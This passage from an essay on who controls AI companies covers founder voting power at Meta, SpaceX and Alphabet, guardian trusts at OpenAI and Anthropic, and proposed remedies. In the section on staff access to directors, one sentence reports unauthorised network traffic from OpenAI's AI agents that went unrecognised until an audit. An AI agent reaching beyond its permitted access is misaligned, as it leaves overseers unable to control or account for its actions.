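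Meta's board defends the dual-class share structure mainly by arguing that it lets directors and managers focus on the long term, and says it reviews the structure regularly. But Zuckerberg can replace any director who concludes that the structure should end, so the directors' continued support is weak evidence that it serves the other shareholders.

### SpaceX

In February 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in a deal between two companies Musk controlled. SpaceX listed on Nasdaq in June. When the share sale closed, SpaceX announced that the banks handling it had used their full option to sell additional shares. That left Musk with 82.3% of the votes.

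Musk holds about 46% of SpaceX's shares, based on figures in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). More than a fifth of his holding is restricted stock, which he can vote now but will keep only if he meets performance and other conditions. That stake would give him about 90% of the votes under the formula, but he has less because about a seventh of his shares are Class A and other people hold some of the Class B.

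Musk also has a protection that Zuckerberg appears to lack, because SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss him. Under the company's charter, only the holders of a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he had 91.6% of that class after the offering. Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters in April 2026 that SpaceX was in effect telling investors that nobody could fire Musk without his consent. Meta's directors can dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could then replace them.

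Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called SpaceX's protection of Elon Musk from dismissal by its board "not common" and noted that boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive, according to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. In *Wagner*, a Delaware court struck down an insurance founder's contractual veto over his son's dismissal. SpaceX is a Texas company and put Musk's protection in its charter, where corporate law generally allows more departures from the board's usual authority than in a contract.

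The charter would also preserve much of Musk's control if he sold most of his shares. As long as any Class B shares exist, their holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the current eight. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk would need only slightly more than that number to choose the five directors and block his own removal. That is about 3.6% of the company, compared with 9.1% in the simple formula. He could sell roughly 90% of his Class B shares and still choose most of the board, although his share of all the votes would fall to about a quarter.

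Musk's heirs might inherit his voting power, because SpaceX's Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they pass to family members and certain trusts. The company can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and related entities.

The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected in a June 9, 2026 letter to SpaceX that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in the company's governance even as their economic stake grew (CII, 2026). Investors bought the shares anyway, presumably because they thought Musk's leadership was worth the loss of influence or that they could sell if he did badly. Selling protects investors who get out early, but it does not protect people outside the company who might be harmed by its AI systems.

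SpaceX's charter also weakens directors' control over what Musk does elsewhere. He runs Tesla, which develops its own AI, and several smaller companies. SpaceX gives up any claim to many business opportunities that come to its directors, unless someone offers them to a director expressly and solely in that role. Directors would therefore have difficulty objecting if they thought Musk had taken a promising AI project to another of his companies.

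### Alphabet

Alphabet's co-founders together hold most of the votes but do not run the company. Larry Page has 27.4% and Sergey Brin has 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Both are directors and employees. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has less than 1%.

Page and Brin control 52.7% of the votes with 6.2% of the shares. They need so few because Alphabet has a third class of stock, Class C, with no votes. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 5,456 million Class C shares out of about 12,116 million in April 2026. With 45% of the shares non-voting, the threshold for control falls from 9.1% of the company to 5%. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, which reduces the founders' ownership without reducing their voting power. A sale of new shares later in 2026 cut Class B's portion of the votes only from 58.9% to 58.83%, Alphabet told buyers.

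Pichai is one of Alphabet's ten directors, along with Page, Brin and seven people whom the company considers independent. Six votes would be enough to dismiss him if everyone attended and the bylaws didn't require more, so the independent directors could do it without the founders. But Page and Brin could together replace those directors and bring him back. They could also elect a board that would dismiss him if the other directors refused to.

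Alphabet's two founders know the business well and together hold a majority of the votes. If they agree to remove Pichai, they don't need to organise thousands of other shareholders, which makes him easier to remove than most chief executives of large companies. Their votes protect him only while both support him. If they disagreed, neither would have a majority. Page would need another 22.6% of the votes, almost half of those that neither founder holds, to elect his own candidates to the board.

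The independent directors have much less power if Pichai and both founders agree. Suppose all three wanted to release a powerful model quickly and the other seven directors wanted more testing. The seven could outvote them once, but Page and Brin could then change the board. Alphabet therefore has a working check on a chief executive whom the founders distrust, but not on the founders.

Alphabet's outside shareholders voted heavily in favor of ending this arrangement. At the June 2026 meeting, a proposal for equal voting received 31.1% of the votes. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the official results, support was about 95.9% excluding Class B votes. That calculation assumes every Class B share voted against the proposal. If holders of 5% of the Class B shares had not voted, support among other shareholders would still have been about 87%.

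Founders' votes also protect individual directors. Alphabet's directors need a majority of the votes present, and the board expects anyone who falls short to offer to resign, under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*. John Hennessy, the chair, won 85% of the vote in June. Without the Class B votes, on the same assumption, he would have won about 54%, and a slightly larger protest would have put his seat in doubt.

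### Independent directors and the Tesla pay case

Stock exchange rules on director independence deal mainly with employment, payments and family ties. A director can satisfy them and still be a close friend of the chief executive, or have made a fortune from that person's companies. Delaware's courts examined this problem in detail in a lawsuit over Musk's pay at Tesla.

In 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk stock options worth up to $55.8 billion if the company met targets for market value and business performance. Musk owned 21.9% of Tesla and had no supervoting shares. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued on the company's behalf. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, ruled for him and cancelled the options.

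McCormick found that Musk had controlled the process although he held far less than half the votes. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the compensation committee, had known Musk for 15 years. Antonio Gracias, another member who worked on the plan, had done business with Musk for more than 20 years and regularly went on holiday with Musk's family. Tesla's general counsel, who acted as a go-between, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Musk proposed the terms and largely set the timetable, and the directors barely negotiated. Tesla's shareholders had approved the plan, but McCormick discounted their vote because Tesla had told them that the directors were independent.

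The shareholders approved the package again in June 2024, but McCormick ruled that December that a second vote could not restore it. On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation. It held that taking away all the options went too far, because Musk would have received nothing for six years of work, and it awarded $1 in nominal damages. The justices disagreed about whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties, so they decided the appeal on the remedy and neither endorsed nor overturned McCormick's account of how close the directors were to Musk.

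Ehrenpreis and Gracias now sit on SpaceX's compensation and nominating committee, which Ehrenpreis chairs. The committee recommends or approves Musk's pay and suggests candidates for the board. Its third member, Luke Nosek, co-founded PayPal with Musk. SpaceX's board considers Ehrenpreis and Nosek independent, but not Gracias. SpaceX can still keep Gracias on the committee because it is a controlled company.

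Gracias also runs the investment firm Valor. More than three-quarters of the money from SpaceX's offering was already committed, partly to repay debt held by Valor, Fortune (2026) reported. Valor's funds also held 503 million SpaceX shares, worth about $68 billion at the offering price. A stake that large could give Gracias more reason to oppose Musk if he damages the company than a director who only collects a fee would have. But most of its value depends on Musk's staying and succeeding, and it would give Gracias little reason to act on a safety concern that did not threaten the share price.

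### What shareholders can still take to court

Lawsuits matter more when shareholders can't outvote a founder. Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat every shareholder proposal at Meta, but he couldn't use them to end a suit over the company's handling of users' data, which he and other current and former directors agreed in November 2025 to settle for $190 million. NorthStar's proposal called this the second-largest settlement of its kind.

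Delaware's 2025 corporate law amendments made new cases of this kind harder to bring. They protect some conflicted deals from challenge and narrow the definition of a controlling shareholder. A shareholder with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board now counts as controlling only with at least a third of the votes and real power over management. Musk's 21.9% of Tesla would not have been enough, so a similar pay plan today would probably face a more lenient review.

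Under the amendments, courts also now presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence standard. A shareholder needs substantial, specific facts to prove otherwise. The board can therefore help settle in advance a question that McCormick investigated at trial. Shareholders can also see fewer internal records before they sue. They can usually get minutes and board papers, but not the emails and messages that often show how a decision was really made.

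SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas within weeks of McCormick's first ruling. Texas law presumes that directors and officers of listed companies acted in good faith and on an informed basis. To hold them liable, a shareholder must disprove at least one of the law's presumptions and show a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Grossly careless oversight of an AI release would probably not meet that test.

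To sue on SpaceX's behalf, shareholders must hold 3% of its shares, or about 395 million, which were worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Tornetta held nine Tesla shares when he sued that company. SpaceX's prospectus lists everyone with more than 5% of a voting class, which would include any outside investor with 395 million Class A shares. Apart from Musk, the only holder large enough was Gracias, through Valor's funds. Smaller shareholders could pool their holdings, but they would need to find one another and agree to share the cost.

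Shareholders who can sue SpaceX face further limits. Its bylaws send disputes to the Texas Business Court, or to private arbitration if a court refuses to transfer them there. Shareholders give up jury trials and cannot bring class actions without the company's agreement. SpaceX has warned that a court might refuse to enforce some of these terms.

The rules for shareholder proposals are almost as strict. A shareholder who wants a vote on, for example, an independent review of Grok's safety must have held $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months. They must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so no one can do this without asking Musk for his support.

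Regulators have more power over a controlling founder than most shareholders do. After Musk posted in 2018 that he was considering taking Tesla private and had secured the funding, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of misleading investors. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations, paid $20 million and stepped down as Tesla's chairman for three years, but remained chief executive. Regulators can only impose such penalties when someone has broken a law they enforce, and very little US law covers the decision to release an AI model.

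### Private laboratories

Founders of newer AI companies have negotiated similar power while their companies are still private. Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. According to press reports that year, her vote on its board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If there were four others, she would have five votes to their four. The reports also said that the founders hold shares with 100 votes each and let Murati vote those shares for them. If all other shares have one vote each, holders of about 1% of the company can outvote everyone else.

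Either of these terms would protect Murati, and together they make it almost impossible to dismiss her against her will. The extra board votes let her block any motion to dismiss her, and the founders' shares stop other shareholders from replacing the board to get around this. Investors sometimes renegotiate such terms when a company needs more money, so her position may be different in late 2026.

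Much less is public about Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever now leads. The company said at its launch that its business model would insulate its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. This insulation could protect the board, Sutskever or both, and the company has said little about who could dismiss him. Outsiders can obtain a Delaware company's charter, which sets out the voting rights of each class of shares. But agreements about how shareholders will vote, like the one reported at Thinking Machines, usually stay private until a company prepares to go public.

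## Arguments for and against limiting a board's power over the chief executive

Founder voting control protects a chief executive from the board. If Meta's directors dismissed Mark Zuckerberg, he could replace them and return. People often confuse this with control by a nonprofit or trust, which protects the board from investors. OpenAI's directors can dismiss Sam Altman even if every shareholder wants him to stay, because the shareholders did not choose them.

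Companies defend both founder voting control and boards that answer to a mission as ways to put a long-term purpose ahead of quick profits. A founder who holds most of the votes has less to fear from directors than the head of an ordinary company, but a chief executive whose board answers to a mission may have more to fear, because good financial results don't guarantee the directors' support.

| Company | Can the directors dismiss the chief executive for good? | Can outside investors replace the directors? |
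|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listed company | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No, because Zuckerberg can replace them | Only if Zuckerberg agrees |
| SpaceX | No, unless Elon Musk agrees | Only if Musk agrees |
| Alphabet | Yes, unless both founders object | Only with the support of one founder |
| OpenAI | Yes in law, but staff and investors reversed the dismissal of 2023 | They can remove up to a third each year, but cannot choose replacements |
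| Anthropic | Yes, but the founders could reverse some majorities | No, because the Trust and the founders choose them |

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which protects some directors from investors, and a special founders' share, which protects Dario Amodei from the directors. Arguments for the Trust therefore don't support the founders' share, although the company presents the two together as protection for its mission.

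### The case for founder control

The most common argument for limiting a board's power over the chief executive is that ambitious projects take longer than investors will wait. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, writes in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that large investment firms push managers to deliver returns right away or face replacement. Founders want to escape this pressure, and a founder with a majority of the votes can spend heavily through several bad years without losing the job.

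Founders who can outvote shareholders still need other people's money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors and suppliers made those commitments because they expect fast growth. Founders cannot use their votes to cancel a contract or make anyone fund the next data centre.

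Founder control also prevents takeovers, because a founder who holds most of the votes can refuse every offer. Takeovers can push a company into what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift. But other arrangements prevent takeovers without protecting the chief executive. Fried and Reiter point out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation's control of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk deters bidders and makes campaigns by activist hedge funds almost impossible. Novo Nordisk still replaced its chief executive in 2025, after its share price fell sharply.

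Founders may also care more about the company's original purpose than any successor would, as Anthropic argues of its own founders. But founders keep their votes even if their views change. In February 2026, while its founders were running the company, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Whether or not that was wise, founder control did not keep the commitment in place and would not do so in future.

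Boards can also be wrong. OpenAI's directors relied heavily on secondhand evidence and dismissed Altman without hearing his side. If he had held most of the votes, the company would have avoided five days of chaos. But a mistaken dismissal is easier to correct than a mistaken decision to keep someone. OpenAI took Altman back within five days, whereas a company that cannot dismiss its founder must keep even a bad one. Famous chief executives are more likely to be reinstated, though. Few employees would threaten to resign over a capable but little-known one, so a mistaken dismissal would probably stand.

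### The case against founder control

The main objection to limiting a board's power is that nobody can then remove a founder who makes serious mistakes or misleads the board. While on OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley concluded that they could not rely on what Sam Altman told them. Directors at a founder-controlled company who reached the same conclusion could only argue with the founder or resign.

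Defenders of founder control reply that founders have more to lose than anyone else. Musk owns about 46% of SpaceX, so a decision that destroys $100 billion of its value costs him about $46 billion. This gives him good reason to avoid decisions that hurt shareholders, but little reason to avoid harming outsiders if the company never has to pay for the harm. The incentive also weakens as founders sell or give away shares but keep their votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin would together bear only about $6 billion of a $100 billion loss at Alphabet.

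A second problem is that directors owe their seats to the person they oversee. Supporters of founder control say that such directors can still give honest advice, and that a sensible founder wants to hear it. That is probably true of many decisions, but least likely when the founder's own interests are at stake. A Delaware judge found that Tesla's directors barely negotiated over Musk's pay in 2018, when he had only 21.9% of the votes.

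Critics also object that founder control leaves a few people in charge of a technology that could affect everyone. Altman offered one answer in a November 2026 podcast interview, saying the world is much better off with several AI companies competing and taking somewhat different approaches, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). He worried about humans losing control of AI, and about one person, company or country becoming too powerful.

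Competition limits what a founder can do to customers, who can switch to another product, but it does not stop a founder from releasing a dangerous system, and it can make every company hurry. As Rosenbacke and colleagues explain, a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. In the same interview, Altman suggested that some people left OpenAI to start rivals because they trusted only themselves to build the technology. Such people have an obvious reason to choose a company structure that lets nobody overrule them.

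Replacing a founder with a trust or a nonprofit board also leaves power with a small group. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on Anthropic's five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." But splitting power between a chief executive and a separate group at least means neither has to be trustworthy all the time.

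### What share prices can show

Founder-controlled companies have done better on the stock market in their first few years than other companies, which one might not expect if founder control were bad for shareholders. The finance professor Jay Ritter compared technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980 with similar stocks. Lichtenberg reports that over their first three years, companies with more than one class of shares beat those stocks by about 19 percentage points, while companies with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points.

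Founder votes may not have caused the better returns. Founders can usually demand extra votes only when investors are very keen to buy the shares, so the companies with several share classes may have been better to begin with, which researchers call a selection problem.

Ritter's results, an average of 19 points for companies with several share classes and −2.4 points for single-class companies, could arise even if founder control had no effect. Suppose that strong companies beat similar stocks by 30 points and ordinary ones trail them by 10, whatever their voting rights. If 72.5% of the companies with several share classes are strong, their average is 0.725 × 30 − 0.275 × 10, or 19 points. If only 19% of the single-class companies are strong, their average is 0.19 × 30 − 0.81 × 10, or −2.4 points.

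Selection may not explain the whole gap, however. If investors had known which companies were strong, they would have paid more for the shares at the start, and later returns would have been ordinary. Investors must therefore have underestimated the strong companies, or something else helped those companies. A few very large successes could also have raised the average.

Three years is also too short to judge control that may last for decades. Finance researchers have compared the market values of companies with two share classes and similar single-class companies over longer periods. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that companies with two share classes tend to be worth more when they list, but lose this advantage within roughly six to nine years. In *Sticking Around Too Long?*, Kim and Michaely (2019) also found that young companies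 with two classes trade at a premium, but become less valuable and less efficient than their single-class counterparts as they mature.

One explanation is that a founder's knowledge matters most when a company is young, while the chance that the founder is no longer the right leader grows every year. If a founder has a 4% chance each year of ceasing to be the right leader, the chance that this has happened is about 18% after five years and 46% after fifteen. But these studies have a selection problem too. Founders of healthy companies may be more willing to give up their extra votes, so the older companies whose founders keep them could be weaker for other reasons.

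Averages are also weak evidence about a particular company. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2012. Both are past the age at which the advantage usually disappears, yet they are among the world's most valuable companies. The studies give shareholders good reason to doubt that founder control should be permanent, but they don't show that Zuckerberg or Alphabet's founders should lose it now.

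Share prices are even less useful for judging the public's interests. Strine lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline among the products companies sold that did great harm to society. He argues that shareholders often get back more than they invested from companies that never make up for the harm. A founder who took large risks with other people's safety could therefore produce excellent returns for years.

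### Can mission guardians do too much?

Critics of mission guardians, such as the directors of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trustees, usually argue that they will do too little. A company can pay managers for raising profits, but nobody can measure a decision's benefit to humanity well enough to reward guardians for it. Investors, founders and employees with shares also have reasons to oppose the guardians.

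Fried and Reiter agree, but argue that guardians may also do too much. Because investors can't replace them, guardians may go ahead with a plan that hurts investors and sets back the guardians' own mission. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company that first tried the arrangement.

Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To win the deal, it agreed to an eleven-member board on which nine independent directors would choose their own successors. These directors were responsible for the brand and its social mission, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

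The Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever kept their disputes private for about two decades. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In 2021 the directors decided to end sales in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Israeli law prevented Zinger from refusing to sell in particular places, so Ben & Jerry's could end sales in the territory only by leaving Israel altogether.

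Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive Unilever had chosen for Ben & Jerry's added a sentence to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors disowned the sentence in a statement to NBC. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever's value fell by almost $10 billion, though it had published disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but many other things also affected the share price.

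In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to run the business in Israel and the disputed territory, so the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They sued Unilever twice, and Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum then limited directors to nine years' service, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

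The case shows how much guardians can cost investors, but it is a poor guide to dismissing a chief executive, because the directors had no power to dismiss theirs. The staff answered to a chief executive Unilever had chosen, and he could change the directors' announcement. Directors with full control of the company might have harmed Unilever even more, but they would have been less likely to get the opposite of what they wanted. The actual directors' failure can therefore support giving guardians more power as well as giving them none. Fried is not entirely an outsider, because he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute that his and Reiter's paper covers.

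Their other failed example is OpenAI in 2023, but nobody can know whether the company would be safer today if the directors had kept Altman. Toner does not think the vote to remove him was a mistake. In a November 2026 interview on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, she said she would of course do it again and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026).

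### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Self-appointed groups control some successful companies without such conflicts. A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes chooses every director of The Hershey Company, the chocolate maker, and the trustees choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk in a similar way.

Fried and Reiter argue that the examples of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure OpenAI's investors. Hershey's trust funds a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation supports medical research, hospitals and humanitarian work. Both depend on money from their companies, so they do best when those companies are profitable. OpenAI's mission, however, is to ensure that AI benefits humanity, which may require the company to give up a profitable product.

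Conflicts can arise even when everyone wants profit. Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors left in late 2025 after disagreeing with the foundation about how to renew the board. But that dispute was about how to run a drug company that had lost ground to a competitor, so it fits Fried and Reiter's distinction.

OpenAI may also be closer to Hershey than Fried and Reiter suggest, because the OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes largely from its stake in the company. They acknowledge that this could make the Foundation's directors less willing to sacrifice profit. If the directors come to see their job mainly as giving money away, the Foundation will have fewer conflicts with investors but will also be a weaker check on Altman.

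### A right to dismiss the guardians

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of shareholders can end the Trust, which they think makes guardians workable. Fried told Gioino that trustees who might lose their positions would back off when investors strongly opposed a plan, but could still influence the company's direction. The shareholders' power also weakens the trustees, and Fried and Reiter accept that it increases the risk that the trustees will do too little.

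They expect that investors would not use this right if humanity were really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. That assumes investors would recognise the danger. In a serious dispute, trustees and investors would probably disagree about whether the danger was real, and the investors would have a lot of money at stake in the answer.

Anthropic's listing, which came after Fried and Reiter's May 2026 paper, changed who can overrule the Trust. The founders and employees can now probably do so together, without outside investors. Fried and Reiter wanted investors to restrain trustees who behaved unreasonably, but Amodei's closest colleagues may now be able to end the Trust for opposing him.

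Fried and Reiter's evidence comes from Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, which they count as the only companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit. These arrangements lasted about 32 years in total, counting Ben & Jerry's up to its 2021 dispute and the other two up to December 2026. They broke down twice, or about once every 16 years. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anything from once every four years to once every 130. Investors could not dismiss the guardians at either company where the arrangement broke down, but Anthropic's arrangement is only three years old and untested.

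Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail. They say they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society, and they doubt that its current directors will repeat the events of 2023. They describe a long-term risk, because nobody can predict who will hold these seats in 20 years. They make a strong case that guardians are dangerous for investors, but a much weaker one that the public would be better off without them.

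The prediction that few companies will appoint guardians looks reasonable so far. Gioino notes that Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, who both helped to bring about the events at OpenAI, did not appoint guardians at their own companies. That is only weak evidence that guardians don't work, since founders rarely want to appoint someone who can overrule them.

### Do AI companies need rules from outside?

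In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that OpenAI's experience showed AI companies must not govern themselves, because self-government cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make money. According to The Decoder, they pointed out that OpenAI had not published the law firm's report on Altman's dismissal, and that many safety staff had since left.

They were generalising from a single board that had acted hastily and secretly, and they had lost their seats in the dispute. But their argument doesn't depend on who was right about Altman. Infobae reported that when Toner was asked in November 2026 whether he is trustworthy, she said her position was clear and added that we are in a bad way if our hopes for the future depend on one trustworthy person. She wants different structures and more people involved in the decisions.

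Strine reaches a similar view from the history of business. He compares companies to footballers in a badly refereed match, where even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half. He wants companies that use AI to be strictly liable at first for harm the AI causes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Later, companies might be able to defend themselves by showing that their systems were safer than human decisions. Courts would also look past subsidiaries until they found an owner with enough money to pay.

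Strict liability would make ordinary boards more useful for safety. If harm to outsiders cost shareholders money, directors who cared only about shareholders would still have reason to dismiss a reckless chief executive. But this works only for harm the company can pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $5 billion by releasing a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is bad for society. But the shareholders can lose only the $1 trillion their company is worth, so their expected loss is $1 billion and the release looks profitable to them. Strine would make individual investors pay for the rest of the damage, which would be a radical change to company law.

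Others want regulators to act before any harm occurs. David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in autumn 2026. He argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that still makes a difference, with consequences for those who fail to act. As a first step, they want every AI company to say publicly who inside it can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A proper answer would have to include a named person, a date, a number that others can verify, and a way to stop the system that someone has used or tested.

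By this standard, most companies' answers are incomplete. OpenAI can name Zico Kolter, whose committee can halt a release, and the date of its agreement with California's attorney general. But it has not published the number of decisions his committee has changed or an example of a halted release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that leaves decisions about dangerous models to the board. SpaceX can name Musk, but his decisions are the ones somebody else would need to stop.

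Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that publishing the answers would not by itself stop anyone. They start with publication because a company can do it alone, without slowing its work or revealing technical secrets. Next they propose contracts that let an outside supervisor halt a system, and then laws. But a company with embarrassing answers has little reason to volunteer them, so the companies that most need scrutiny may be the last to take part.

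### Which repairs would have helped?

Expiry dates on founders' extra votes would matter most at Meta. If Zuckerberg's extra votes had expired seven years after the company listed, other shareholders could have elected an independent board from 2019, or voted to extend his control if they were happy with him. Expiry dates would not have been needed at OpenAI or Nvidia, since neither Altman nor Huang held a majority of the votes. Once a founder's extra votes expired, however, the company would face the short-term pressure Strine describes. A company with a public mission would need some other protection, such as a trust whose power did not end on the same date.

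There is evidence that the benefits of founder control fade within about ten years. The expiry rule on Anthropic's founders' share does little to address this, because the share could still last for decades.

Direct access to staff would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, if employees had felt safe talking to them. The directors received complaints from senior people but did not check them properly, partly because they feared Altman would find out. If they had already been meeting staff regularly without managers, a few extra conversations would not have alerted anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest letting an outside supervisor see the names of employees who object to a decision, while the public sees only a summary. They compare this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it.

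OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why staff need protection when they speak to directors. Even if the company was right to dismiss them, other employees may now be less willing to speak to directors. Access to staff also helps directors less when the staff don't understand the problem themselves. Some OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026, but they did not realise how serious it was until an audit in July.

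A prepared successor would have made it easier to dismiss Altman. OpenAI had three chief executives in three days, and the replacements had no time to win the staff's support. In *AI #194*, thezvi writes that Huang had more than 50 direct reports at Nvidia and no succession plan, and thinks he deliberately made himself hard to dismiss. The board could still appoint its finance chief as interim chief executive, but that was not enough to prevent his return. Directors could prepare better by asking a possible successor to run the company for a few weeks each year while the chief executive is away. Employees would get used to working for someone else, and the directors would learn what depends on the chief executive.

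Publishing the terms of trusts and similar agreements would take little effort, and would tell investors and employees in advance who can overrule whom. It would not have saved OpenAI's board, because investors already knew that the mission came first and that they might lose their whole investment, and they still fought its decision to fire Sam Altman. At Anthropic, earlier publication would have let outsiders see how easily shareholders could end the Trust, and perhaps press for a stronger one before the listing. The contract that sets out the powers of Kolter's committee at OpenAI should be public for the same reason.

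A regulator is the only one of these remedies that could constrain Musk or Zuckerberg without their consent. A regulator that received OpenAI's safety approvals directly could also have told the company's directors whether Altman's account of the GPT-4 reviews was accurate, so they would not have had to depend on Sutskever's memo. In 2025, attorneys general did something comparable when they persuaded OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control.

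Government involvement has its own danger, because a government that can influence who runs an AI company may protect a friendly chief executive or punish a critical one. At Nvidia, for example, President Trump publicly supported Huang's return, and the board cited input from senior officials when it reinstated him. It would be safer to let a regulator check safety information and halt dangerous releases, and to leave the choice of chief executive to the board. The regulator could still abuse its power to halt releases, so companies would need a quick way to challenge its decisions in court.
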